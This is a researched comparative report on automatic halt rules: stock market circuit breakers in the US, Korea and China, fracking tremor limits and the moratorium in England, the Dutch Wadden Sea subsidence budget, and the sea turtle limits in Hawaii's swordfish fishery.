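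The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But it was judging its members' own rule, with advice from large trading firms. Prices might also have settled without a halt, and government action affected the market in those weeks. For instance, the S&P 500 rose by 6 per cent on 17 March after the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes over time between affected and unaffected trading to try to isolate the effect of the halts. Immediately after trading reopened, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

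### Halts and near misses in 2025 and 2026

The US rule has not halted the market since March 2020. In the past two years, the S&P 500 came closest to triggering a halt on 4 April 2025, when it lost nearly 6 per cent, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026). On 5 November 2026 a sell-off in AI companies caused the index to fall 4.4 per cent, as AP reported in *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. The index closed that day about 200 points above the first threshold.

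South Korea's exchange has halted trading far more often. Its thresholds are 8, 15 and 20 per cent, and the first halt begins when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down by at least 8 per cent for a minute. Trading stops for 20 minutes, then a ten-minute auction follows (UA.News, *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%*, 2026). The halt on 6 November 2026 was the year's tenth according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), though other outlets counted eleven. The totals in India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026) imply only six halts before 2026.

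One reason is that the halts depend on the KOSPI index, and two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up more than half of its weight, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. Heavy selling of those two stocks can therefore stop trading in all the others. The KOSPI lost almost half its value between early July and late November, so the halts were not obviously false alarms. But they were frequent enough to become routine, which Greenspan and Gould had hoped to avoid.

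Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, which suspends computerised "program" trading for five minutes after a 5 per cent fall in index futures. The exchange used it for the second session running on 23 November 2026, with the KOSPI down 5.1 per cent (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Thailand halted all stock trading on 4 March 2026 after an 8.01 per cent fall, which *SET triggers circuit breaker after 8.01% plunge* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) attributed to gas prices and conflict in the Middle East.

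### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced its own market-wide rule on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. The indicator was the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 per cent move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. It was down 5 per cent early in the afternoon and 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it was down 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of the opening and 7 per cent a minute or two after the halt ended. Trading closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

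After the first halt, the market needed to fall by only another 2.1 per cent (from 95 to 93 per cent of the previous close) to reach the second threshold, compared with 6.5 per cent in the US. The second Chinese threshold also ended trading for the day, while the second US threshold stops it for 15 minutes. Anyone who might need cash that day therefore had good reason to sell as soon as the market reopened, before everyone else did.

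The US thresholds of 1997 had the same two faults. They were less than three percentage points apart when the Dow reached them, and the second closed the market for the day. The 1998 report had already suggested that fear of an early close might have accelerated the selling.

The two thresholds were close together, and the first, at 5 per cent, was also low for such a volatile market. China already limited most individual shares to a 10 per cent move each day. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On 11 January, when the rule was no longer in force, the CSI 300 again fell by 5 per cent but did not reach a 7 per cent loss.

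In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues judge that the halts failed and find that their effects spilled over between two classes of Chinese shares. Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told its business school, MIT Sloan, that the experiment had clearly failed but that the cause of the failure was still in question.

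### The magnet effect

One suspected cause is the magnet effect, the rush to trade before a halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it formally in 1994. A large investor normally spreads its sales over time, because selling everything at once drives down the price it receives. If trading might halt before it finishes, the investor has to weigh the lower price against the risk of being unable to sell the rest.

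Selling early to avoid a trading halt can trigger it. Suppose the market is down 6.3 per cent, trading halts at 7 per cent, and large funds want to sell shares this afternoon. If they sell half now and half later, the first round leaves the index down 6.8 per cent, and buyers have time to appear before the second. If they fear a halt and sell everything now, the index ends up down 7.3 per cent and trading halts.

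*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares, while others are pessimistic. The optimists cannot sell during a halt, so a large enough fall in value could wipe out their wealth. As prices near the threshold, they therefore sell shares to reduce their borrowing, but the pessimists will buy only at lower prices. Volatility rises sharply near the threshold, and a halt becomes more likely.

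Volatility has a large effect on the chance of a halt. If an index moves at random, the chance that it touches a level d below its present value within an hour is 2Φ(−d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of its hourly moves and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the threshold one percentage point away and σ at 1 point, the chance is 32 per cent. If nervous trading raises σ to 1.5 points, the chance rises to 50 per cent. At the lower volatility, about a third of such approaches would end in a halt even if nobody reacted to the threshold, which makes it hard for researchers to show that the threshold changed the market's behaviour.

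The evidence from 1997 for a magnet effect is mixed. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found no clear effect before the first halt. At 1:59 pm the Dow came within seven points of the threshold, then recovered by about 70. After trading reopened, S&P 500 shares fell by 0.10 per cent a minute, compared with 0.03 per cent in the hour and a half before the first halt. The gap between buying and selling prices was also about 50 per cent wider than on a comparison day. The staff thought this was consistent with a magnet effect at the second threshold, but said one event could not prove it, partly because the fall came in bursts and did not steadily accelerate.

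In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited the Chinese experience and recommended raising the first US threshold back to 10 per cent. The MWCB Working Group disagreed after March 2020. It pointed out that the index fell by 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7, and by 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching 13. On the other halt days the index also fell past 7 per cent and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

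These observations are evidence against a strong magnet effect at 13 per cent, but weaker evidence against one at 7 per cent. A magnet effect should appear as hurried selling before a halt, whereas the day's low depends largely on what happens afterwards. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, in response to overnight news, which left traders little time to react to the threshold. The market approached the threshold gradually during the day only on 18 March. Chen and colleagues report that their own analysis of market data supports the model's predictions.

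The case for a magnet effect is therefore strongest where a second threshold is close to the first and ends the day's trading, as in 1997 and in China. The obvious remedy is to set the thresholds further apart. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering the halt by the market's volatility instead of its price. This reduces the effect in the paper's model, but traders and the public would find a volatility threshold harder to follow than a percentage fall. A magnet effect would not by itself make halts a mistake, since Chen and colleagues find that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

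### Reopening by the clock

After the 15-minute halt, trading resumes once only technical conditions are met, such as a completed auction and a published price band for each share. Nobody has to show that the danger has passed. During the March 2020 halts, exchanges and regulators stayed on a conference call throughout to coordinate, but they did not have to agree that reopening was wise.

A fixed time limit suits stock market halts because a long halt is itself harmful, cutting people off from their money and leaving everyone without current prices. A short halt also does little harm if it is triggered by a false alarm, so the threshold can be set lower. Exchanges have been able to shorten the first halt from an hour to 15 minutes partly because faster computers clear a backlog of orders sooner.

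Deliberation about the rule happens between crises. Exchanges file proposed changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment before it decides. After the 1997 halt, regulators met the exchanges within a month, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing in January 1998, and the new thresholds took effect that April. The review of the 2020 halts began with a task force of about 45 people from exchanges, regulators and trading firms. The task force considered starting the rule at 9:45 am, or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes, and decided against both because the opening is often the most volatile part of the day. Experts did most of the deliberating, and ordinary savers had little part beyond the right to comment.

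Such reviews can lapse in calm markets, as the quarterly ones planned in 1988 did. The data system now recalculates the percentage thresholds every morning, so those quarterly reviews are no longer needed.

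## Earthquake and subsidence limits on gas extraction in England and the Netherlands

A halt to gas extraction can leave the danger in place for a while, whereas a stock exchange's trading halt stops the selling at once. Fluid pumped into rock keeps spreading after the pumps stop, and land above a gas field can go on sinking after the wells close. England's rule stopped the pumps when a tremor reached a magnitude too small for people to feel. The Dutch rule limits how fast the bed of the Wadden Sea may sink, so gas companies have to plan years ahead to stay within it.

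### How pumping causes earthquakes

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, frees gas from shale by pumping in water and sand at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. The cracking itself produces only minute tremors. Larger ones can follow if the fluid reaches a fault, an old break in the rock whose two sides are under strain but locked together by friction. The fault slips when

τ > μ(σ − p)

where τ is the stress dragging the sides past each other, σ the stress pressing them together, p the pressure of the fluid in the rock, and μ the coefficient of friction.

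On a fault two kilometres down, the normal stress (σ) might be 50 megapascals, the fluid pressure (p) 20 megapascals and the friction coefficient (μ) 0.6. Friction can then resist a shear stress of 0.6 × (50 − 20), or 18 megapascals, so a fault under 17 megapascals stays locked. If pumping raises the fluid pressure by 2 megapascals, friction can resist only 16.8 and the fault slips. The fluid releases strain that was already there, so the size of the earthquake depends heavily on the fault, which geologists may not have mapped.

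Most fracking does not trigger earthquakes above magnitude 3. Even in British Columbia and Alberta, where fracking-induced earthquakes are unusually common, only about 0.3 per cent of wells have been linked to one of that size.

After pumping stops, the pressure falls near the well but can keep rising further out. The increase takes roughly four times as long to reach a fault twice as far away, so a fault may slip days after the last injection. Seismologists call the resulting tremors trailing events.

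British regulators measure tremors by local magnitude, written ML. Drill or Drop (2018), a news site about onshore oil and gas in the UK, explains that each whole number means a tenfold increase in the maximum displacement of the ground. Each whole number also means about 32 times as much energy released. A tremor of 2.9 therefore moves the ground about 250 times as much as one of 0.5, and releases about 4,000 times the energy. What people feel depends on the earthquake's depth and the soil under their homes as well as its magnitude. The fracking tremors in Lancashire were only about two kilometres deep, so people could feel fairly small ones.

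### Where the 0.5 limit came from

The gas company Cuadrilla carried out Britain's first shale gas fracking in 2011 at Preese Hall, near Blackpool. The work set off an earthquake of magnitude 2.3 on 1 April and a smaller one in May. According to the trade magazine E&P, fracking then stopped nationwide for 18 months while researchers investigated.

Consultants working for Cuadrilla suggested that future operations should stop at magnitude 1.7. According to Drill or Drop's *The shadow of Preese Hall over UK fracking regulations* (2018), experts who reviewed the matter for the government found that all the tremors before the 2.3 earthquake at Preese Hall had been below 1.7, so the proposed limit would not have stopped the pumps in time. They recommended 0.5 instead, at least for the next few operations.

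Ed Davey, the energy secretary, adopted a threshold of magnitude 0.5 in December 2012. He described it as larger than the level expected from the fracturing of the rock itself, and it is below the level that people notice. The rule became known as the traffic light system.

| Tremor during pumping | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Continue as planned |
| 0 to just under 0.5 (amber) | Continue with caution, possibly at a lower rate, and monitor more closely |
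| 0.5 or above (red) | Stop for at least 18 hours, reduce the pressure in the well and keep monitoring |

Before it could start fracturing, the company had to agree a Hydraulic Fracture Plan with the Environment Agency and the industry's regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority (OGA), now called the North Sea Transition Authority. The plan described the local faults and how the company would control the risk of tremors. After a red light, the OGA compared the tremor's location, magnitude and ground motion with the plan. Work could resume if they were consistent with the plan and the risk was still under control, according to the OGA's *Minor seismic events recorded in the Preston New Road area*.

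The indicator was tremor magnitude, the threshold was 0.5, and the halt was automatic. The regulator had to carry out a technical check before pumping could restart, but no deliberation was required. The plans allowed for minor tremors, so even an expected tremor could stop the pumps. A red light therefore meant that someone had to look at the data before pumping continued, not necessarily that the site was unsafe.

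### Preston New Road, 2018 and 2019

The system had its first real use in October 2018, when Cuadrilla began pumping at Preston New Road, a few kilometres from Preese Hall. The rule stopped work at least four times in two months. The first halt followed a tremor of 0.8 on 26 October. A tremor of 1.1 followed three days later. Cuadrilla described it as "way below anything that can be felt at surface", as quoted in DeSmog's *Who Decides When Fracking Starts and Stops After an 'Earthquake'?* (2018). The largest tremor that year measured 1.5 and occurred on 11 December. The Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update* records another halt on 14 December after a tremor of 0.9.

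The halts were expensive because a company pays for hired pumps and crews even while they stand idle. Cuadrilla said it fully fracked only two of the well's 41 planned stages.

Cuadrilla began pumping at a second well on the site on 15 August 2019. A magnitude 1.6 tremor followed on 21 August. Pumping resumed, then ended on 23 August. A magnitude 2.1 tremor came on the night of 24 August, and a magnitude 2.9 earthquake followed at 8.30 am on 26 August, about three days after the last injection. Many people felt the earthquake, and some reported minor damage to their homes.

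The traffic light system had no effect after this earthquake because a red light only required the company to stop pumping, which it had already done. DeSmog notes that a tremor led to a suspension under the rule only if it occurred during fracking. The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, therefore had to use its wider powers. In *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended*, it announced an open-ended halt while it gathered data and considered whether the assumptions in the company's plan were still sound. The site never resumed fracking.

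### Was 0.5 too low?

The industry had been attacking the limit for months before the August earthquake, mainly by arguing that it stopped work for tremors that harmed nobody. Cuadrilla compared the effect of one tremor to dropping a melon. The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, did not dispute that the tremors were slight. In its *Update on hydraulic fracturing operations at Preston New Road*, director of regulation Tom Wheeler said that several thousand similar events occur naturally in the UK each year, and that only specialist equipment can detect them at the surface.

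Companies also cited looser limits abroad. The think tank Bright Blue described the British limit of magnitude 0.5 as considerably stricter than those in British Columbia, Alberta and Illinois. In Alberta's Fox Creek area, work stops at magnitude 4.0, at which the ground moves about 3,000 times as much as at 0.5. The government's shale gas commissioner, Natascha Engel, resigned in spring 2019 in protest at the restrictions. Lancashire For Shale's *Why Lancashire businesses should be worried about the fracking traffic light system* (2019) accused ministers of abandoning the position on which companies had invested. The complaint had some basis, since the experts had proposed 0.5 for at least the next few operations, and a company could reasonably expect a review once there were data.

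Differences in population density weaken the comparison with North America, because the same tremor does more harm where more people live above it. Calculations for the Eagle Ford shale in Texas give red-light limits ranging from magnitude 2.0 to 5.0 within that region, depending largely on how many people live nearby. Lancashire is far more densely populated than most of Canada's gas-producing areas.

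The case for a low limit depends on how much larger the next tremor might be, not on whether a tremor of magnitude 0.5 is harmful. Earthquakes usually follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the number of tremors of magnitude M or more is proportional to 10^(−bM), with b usually near 1. For every hundred tremors of at least 0.5, there are about ten of at least 1.5 and one of at least 2.5. If the pumps stop at the first tremor to reach 0.5, the chance that this tremor is 2.5 or more is about 1 in 100. With a limit of 1.5, the chance is about 1 in 10. But the higher limit would produce only about a tenth as many red lights, which is why the industry wanted it.

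The law gives only long-run proportions, and a fault may not follow it, so records from fracking sites are a better guide. In most documented cases of fracking earthquakes, the magnitude jumped by less than two units. In a quarter of the cases, it rose further after pumping ended, by up to 1.6 units. These later increases generally came soon after injection, and in most cases there were none after the first few days. A red-light limit may therefore need to be as much as two units below the magnitude of the earthquake the regulator wants to prevent.

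By that estimate, a limit of 0.5 protects against an earthquake of about 2.5, which people would certainly feel at this depth but which would do little damage. A regulator who wanted to prevent only earthquakes of 3.5 and above could set the limit at 1.5. Much of the dispute was about which earthquakes to prevent. The industry compared the limit with the level at which buildings are damaged, while the residents who complained objected to any shaking they could feel. Neither position follows from the seismology.

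The August 2019 earthquake weakened the industry's case and also exposed a weakness in the rule. The largest tremor during pumping had a magnitude of 1.6 and the largest afterwards 2.9, a rise of 1.3, which is well within the range seen elsewhere. A limit of 1.7, which Cuadrilla's consultants had proposed in 2011, would again have let pumping continue until the damage was under way. Yet the limit of 0.5 did not prevent the earthquake either. UKOOG, the industry's trade body, describes the system as a way to manage tremors after pumping as well as during it. A lower limit gives more margin for managing the later tremors, but it can still fail if work resumes after each halt and the company keeps adding fluid near the same fault.

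Nobody knows how large the earthquake would have been without the earlier halts. But companies have fracked only three shale gas wells in Britain at high volume, and two of them produced earthquakes above magnitude 2.

### A moratorium without a number

On 2 November 2019 the government announced a moratorium on fracking in England. The OGA had concluded that it could not accurately predict the probability or size of fracking tremors, and ministers said the halt would last until compelling new evidence showed otherwise. A company needs the energy secretary's consent before it fracks, and under the moratorium the policy is to refuse it.

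This replaced a rule that set a numerical threshold, a minimum pause of 18 hours and an engineer's check. The new rule had no numerical threshold and let a minister judge whether to allow a restart. It left open how much evidence would count as compelling and who would assess it.

On 22 September 2022, Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium on fracking, citing the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The British Geological Survey had just reviewed the science at the government's request and still considered forecasting large fracking earthquakes a scientific challenge. Ministers argued that the country should tolerate more risk and disturbance. An elected government may make that judgment, but it had not met the condition set in 2019 for lifting the moratorium. Truss promised that fracking would go ahead only with local consent, but her government never settled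 how a community would give it. Rishi Sunak replaced Truss in October and restored the moratorium within days. No company fracked during the five weeks it was lifted.

The moratorium covers only large operations, which the law defines as fracking that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a single stage or 10,000 in total (Drill or Drop, *Ban must shut the door on all forms of fracking*, 2026). A company could pump ten stages of 990 cubic metres each and stay below both thresholds. Operators want to use lower-volume methods at Burniston and West Newton-A in Yorkshire and at Wressle in Lincolnshire (Drill or Drop, *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, 2026).

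In a parliamentary debate on 15 September 2026, the energy minister Martin McCluskey defended the distinction. He said that small operations make cracks close to the well in different types of rock, and that there was no clear evidence that they cause tremors people can feel. Alison Hume, the MP whose constituency includes Burniston, said that there was strong evidence of similar risks. McCluskey's argument has some physical basis, because less fluid usually spreads less far. But the danger depends on whether the fluid reaches a strained fault, which regulators cannot tell from the volume alone. Claire Young, who opened the debate, wanted the law to define fracking by its purpose and effects. That definition would be harder to evade, but also harder for a regulator to apply than a meter reading.

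The government introduced its Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026, and the second reading, the first full debate on it, opened on 2 December. The law firm Travers Smith reports in *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) that the bill removes the regulator's power to grant new petroleum licences, and describes fracking as "effectively banned". The energy minister Lord Whitehead told Parliament in June that the moratorium would continue to apply to companies that already hold licences (Whitehead (2026), in *Fracking*). Their position is less final because the moratorium is still a policy, which ministers reversed twice in 2022. Reform UK has promised to bring fracking back if it wins power, according to the BBC's *Labour plans new law to ban fracking permanently*.

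### The Dutch "hand on the tap"

The Wadden Sea is a shallow tidal sea along the northern Dutch coast, and a World Heritage site. Low tide uncovers wide mudflats where birds feed. When a company extracts gas from the rock below, the pressure in the rock falls, so it compacts and the seabed sinks. The tides bring in sand and mud, which can make up for slow sinking. If the seabed sinks or the sea rises too fast, the flats will gradually disappear under water.

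The Dutch rule, called *hand aan de kraan* ("hand on the tap"), sets a subsidence budget for each tidal basin. The government takes the basin's natural capacity to grow with the water, in millimetres a year, and subtracts the rise in sea level. The remainder is the subsidence that gas and salt companies may cause. Pinkegat basin has a capacity of 6 millimetres a year and Zoutkamperlaag one of 5. With an assumed sea-level rise of 3.6 millimetres for 2024, this leaves about 2.4 millimetres for extraction in Pinkegat and 1.4 in Zoutkamperlaag. If subsidence exceeds the budget or harms protected nature, the company must cut production or stop.

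This limit changes with conditions, unlike the thresholds that US exchanges set in 1988, which were a fixed number of points. If the assumed rise in sea level reached 5 millimetres a year, the allowance for Zoutkamperlaag would be zero, even if the gas fields had not changed. Measurements up to 2024 put the actual rise at 3.1 millimetres a year, half a millimetre below the assumed rate. The government revises the allowance every five years and can do so earlier if there is new evidence.

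The rule uses a six-year moving average of subsidence, which smooths out measurement errors but responds slowly. If subsidence in Pinkegat jumped from 1 to 3 millimetres a year, the average would be 2.3 after four years and would pass 2.4 only in the fifth. Companies therefore have to forecast subsidence when they plan production, so they can cut output before the average reaches the limit.

The seabed can also keep sinking after extraction stops, because pressure differences in the rock take time to even out. *Samenvatting advies gaswinning bij Ternaard* (2026), by the Dutch geological adviser TNO, describes how TNO had to assess how far subsidence from a proposed gas field at Ternaard would continue after production ended, and whether the rule could still control it. In England, the 2.9 earthquake came three days after the last injection, but on the Wadden Sea the delay may run to years.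 The harm there is also gradual, which leaves more time to act on a forecast.

NAM, the main gas company there, measures the subsidence and monitors the wildlife. Independent audit committees examine the results every year, and the government sends their advice to parliament. According to the advice that arrived on 18 December 2025, extraction was within the allowance and there was no sign of damage to nature. The limit appears never to have forced a cut in production. Companies may plan cautiously because the limit exists, in which case the rule works without being triggered, or the limit may be loose. Either would produce a run of clean reports, so the audits alone are not enough to establish which is true.

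An advisory board reviewed the method in January 2021 and judged that it had worked, but asked for better analysis of long-term uncertainty about sea-level rise and sedimentation. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government reported that researchers had since done those analyses. A new decision on the allowance followed in 2024, using the latest figures from the Dutch weather institute. The government has not otherwise changed the rule, and said in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025) that any revision was for the next cabinet.

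The largest change since 2024 was the decision not to extract gas at Ternaard, which the minister announced to parliament on 28 November 2025. The company had applied in 2019, and the plan ended through an agreement with the state, without any reading above a limit. The minister said the agreement answered a broad wish of parliament and society. A government letter reports that three quarters of Dutch people think it important for the Wadden Sea to keep its World Heritage status. Many of them were probably concerned with whether gas should be extracted there at all, which a limit in millimetres a year cannot settle.

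The allowance limits how fast the seabed may sink across a whole tidal basin, but it does not directly cap how deep it may sink at one spot. In a Tweede Kamer committee debate, GroenLinks-PvdA MP Van Oosterhout asked how a possible subsidence of 1.61 metres fitted the original permit.

### Who may restart, and what residents can do

At Preston New Road, the company proposed to resume and the regulator checked the tremor against a plan the two had already agreed. After November 2019, the decision passed to the energy secretary. Residents had no formal role at either stage. Lancashire County Council had refused permission for the site in 2015, but the national government overruled it the next year, so residents did not have the final say on whether work started either. They could only protest, petition or turn to their MPs. In January 2026, the government replied to one petition about lower-volume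 fracking by acknowledging local concerns and promising to keep the regulation under review.

In the Netherlands the minister judges whether the conditions hold. The rule has no separate restart test, so a company that had to cut production could raise it again once subsidence was back within the allowance. That could take years because of the six-year average and the continuing subsidence, but it would require no vote or hearing. The public does get more information than in Lancashire. Parliament receives the audits every year, even when nothing has gone wrong, and the government published its draft decision on Ternaard, with TNO's advice, in August 2021, four years before it dropped the plan.

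Residents near gas fields on land have asked for the same result. In a Tweede Kamer debate, one member welcomed the end of the Ternaard plan and asked why the minister could not use the same arguments to stop extraction at Warffum, a village in Groningen province. The member said many houses there were damaged or unsafe.

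## The sea turtle limit in Hawaii's swordfish fishery

The rule for Hawaii's swordfish boats limits how many sea turtles the fleet may hook or entangle. In its early version, the whole fishery closed until 1 January once the fleet reached 17 loggerheads or 16 leatherbacks in a calendar year. The rule had an indicator, a threshold and an automatic halt, but it did not require deliberation before fishing resumed on the fixed date. Public argument was about the threshold, and the loggerhead limit changed five times between 2004 and 2020, twice by court order.

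The boats use longlines, which carry many baited hooks, and set them near the surface to catch swordfish. This "shallow-set" fishing hooks more turtles than the deeper lines the same boats can use for bigeye tuna. A lawsuit over turtles closed the fishery from 2001 to 2004. It reopened with rounder hooks and fish instead of squid as bait. Capture rates then fell by 83 per cent for leatherbacks and 90 per cent for loggerheads, according to *Reducing sea turtle interactions in the Hawaii-based longline swordfish fishery*. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025), which recommends fishing rules for the region, explains that the yearly limits were a safeguard while regulators learned how well the new gear worked.

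### From a hooked turtle to a closure

The National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal regulator, puts an observer on every shallow-set trip. The observer reports each turtle by satellite phone, and the service keeps a running count. When the count reaches the limit, the service's regional administrator must file a closure notice with the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Boats must haul in their gear as soon as they are notified. The administrator confirms the number but has no discretion over whether to close the fishery. The service's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020) sets out this procedure and the current limits.

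The original rule left a delay between the decision to close the fishery and the closure, during which boats could have caught more turtles. The National Marine Fisheries Service removed the delay by emergency rule in March 2006 and told each boat of the closure through its observer's communication equipment. The fishery closed on 20 March, four days before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. The fleet did not exceed the limit, according to the service's *Fisheries in the Western Pacific; Hawaii-based Shallow-set Longline Fishery* (2006).

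Full observer coverage matters because the count is so small. If observers sailed on only one trip in five, the service would multiply their count by five, so each turtle they saw would add five to the estimate, almost a third of the loggerhead limit. If the fleet caught 17 loggerheads and each had a one-in-five chance of being on an observed trip, there would be a 12 per cent chance that observers saw one turtle or none. That chance would be higher if a few trips caught most of the turtles, as happened in 2018.

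### The closures of 2006, 2011, 2018 and 2019

The fishery closed in 2006 when the fleet reached the loggerhead limit, which it had not reached in 2005, according to *Turtle Bycatch Mitigation in the Hawaii Longline Fishery*. It next closed on 18 November 2011, after the year's sixteenth interaction with a leatherback, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles*.

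A court order of 4 May 2018 closed the fishery for the rest of the year, although the fleet had not reached either limit. Two conservation groups, the Turtle Island Restoration Network and the Center for Biological Diversity, had sued in 2012 when the service raised both limits. A district court in Hawaii ruled against them, but they won in part on appeal in December 2017. The appeals court found the service's conclusion that the fishery did not jeopardise loggerheads "arbitrary and capricious". Civil Beat (2018) reports that the parties then settled. In the winter before the closure, the boats had been catching loggerheads at a rate not seen since full observer coverage began, according to minutes of the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2019).

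Under the settlement, the loggerhead limit went back to 17 in January 2019. The fleet reached it, and the fishery closed on 19 March. Crews had released all 17 turtles alive, and the council's scientific committee called the deaths the fishery caused among both species "trivial", according to a council statement carried by Saving Seafood.

The length of each closure depended on when in the year the count reached a limit. The 2006 closure lasted more than nine months and the 2011 closure about six weeks. The season starts in autumn and peaks in spring, so a March closure can cut one season short and delay the next.

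### How the limits changed

Under the Endangered Species Act, the service must write a biological opinion on whether the fishery is likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. It also estimates how many animals the boats will catch and sets conditions. The fishery is exempt from the law's ban on harming these animals only if the service enforces those conditions. The council debates changes to the rules at public meetings, the service publishes a proposal for comment, and opponents can sue.

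| What set the limits | Loggerheads | Leatherbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the 2004 reopening | 17 a year | 16 a year |
| Rule of December 2009 | 46 a year | 16 a year |
| Court order reversing the 2009 increase | 17 a year | 16 a year |
| Rule of November 2012 | 34 a year | 26 a year |
| Court order, from January 2019 | 17 a year | 26 a year |
| Rule of September 2020 | 5 a trip, no fleet limit | 16 a year and 2 a trip |

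The service could nearly triple the loggerhead limit in 2009 because the limit was a forecast of the catch, not an estimate of how many losses the species could withstand. The service wanted to allow more fishing, so it expected the boats to catch more turtles. The Federal Register notice (2009) states that the limits are not the point at which the fishery would endanger either species.

In 2014 the fleet caught 16 leatherbacks, the same number as in 2011, but the fishery stayed open because the limit was by then 26. In its 2025 request to abolish the leatherback limit, the council claimed that the fleet had reached 16 only once in 20 years, but NOAA Fisheries' figures show that it did so twice.

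A new biological opinion in June 2019 estimated that there were about 340,000 North Pacific loggerheads, increasing by 2.3 per cent a year, and about 175,000 western Pacific leatherbacks, declining by 6.1 per cent a year. The 2020 rule therefore removed the fleet-wide limit for loggerheads and lowered the one for leatherbacks from 26 to 16. The service expected the fleet to catch an average of 15.6 loggerheads a year without a limit. If the captures were independent, a limit of 17 would close the fishery in about four years out of ten, so many closures would be false alarms caused by chance variation in a small catch.

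By 8 September 2020 the boats had caught 13 loggerheads, and the service waived the usual 30-day wait so that the old limit would be removed before the fleet reached it. The count affected only the timing of the change, because the scientific opinion was more than a year old and the council had voted for the change in August 2019. Normally, removing a limit just as the count approaches it would defeat the purpose of committing in advance. If the fleet now catches more than 36 loggerheads in a year, the service must reopen its scientific review, but the boats do not automatically have to stop.

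In public comments, critics argued that the fishery would speed up the decline of leatherbacks. The service's model, finished after the opinion, predicted extinction around 2110 with the fishery and 2115 without it. The service called the difference inconsequential because it amounted to less than one nesting female and because projections beyond about ten years are unreliable. The service had at most 17 years of nest counts for an animal with a generation time of about 22 years, so the model is weak evidence for either side. The service admitted that one calculation in its opinion was wrong but said the conclusion did not depend on it. It adopted the rule as proposed.

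### Fleet-wide limits and trip limits

A fleet-wide limit gives individual boats little reason to avoid turtles. Suppose 20 boats share the limit and one captain finds turtles where the swordfish fishing is good. Moving away uses that captain's fuel and fishing time, while all 20 boats benefit from the longer season. Each captain also has a reason to fish early, before the others use up the limit. In 2018, 16 per cent of the trips accounted for 58 per cent of the loggerheads, so a few boats could have closed the fishery for everyone.

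The risk of closure may also have driven boats away. In 2019 only 14 of about 150 longline vessels fished for swordfish, and they set their lines only 300 times, a record low. Environment Hawai‘i's *Wespac* (2020) gives the threat of closure as one of the main reasons for the low numbers, though the closure in March must also have reduced the number of sets.

Since September 2020, a boat that catches five loggerheads or two leatherbacks on one trip has to stop fishing, return to port and stay out of the swordfish fishery for five days. Including travel, it loses at least seven to ten days. The fishing grounds may be 500 to 1,000 nautical miles from port, so cutting a trip short can eliminate the trip's profit. A captain who has already caught three loggerheads therefore has good reason to move elsewhere. The service's scientists applied the five-turtle limit to past records and estimated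 that it would have reduced the 2018 loggerhead catch by 30 per cent, even if no captain had changed course to avoid turtles.

But limits for each trip do not cap the fleet's total catch of loggerheads. If 20 trips each caught four, the fleet would catch 80 without any boat having to stop. The service had earlier proposed yearly limits for each vessel, but the council sided with the industry and rejected them, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *Longliners Chafe at Draft Measures to Protect Endangered Sea Turtles*. The council thought yearly limits would discourage boats from entering the fishery, and that few boats would have several bad trips in a year.

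Under a compromise in the final rule known as "strike two", a boat that reaches the trip limit for the same species twice in a year may not fish for swordfish for the rest of that year. The following year, it must stop until January once it has caught five loggerheads or two leatherbacks, depending on which species' limit it reached. Only one boat reached a trip limit twice in the first five years. The council concludes that the penalty does little for turtles, but a penalty that deterred boats would also rarely be applied.

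### Proposals to remove the leatherback limit in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the council asked the government to abolish both the fleet-wide leatherback limit and the strike-two penalty, in response to President Trump's order to reduce the burdens on US fishing. In July 2026 the head of NOAA Fisheries, Piñeiro Soler, named both changes as priorities in *Reducing Burdens on Domestic Fishing and Increasing Production*. Andrea Treece of Earthjustice, which had represented the conservation groups in the 2012 lawsuit, told Inside Climate News for *NOAA’s New Priorities Put Profits Ahead of Marine Protections* that the agency has no authority to override the councils' procedures, though in this case the council had asked for the changes itself.

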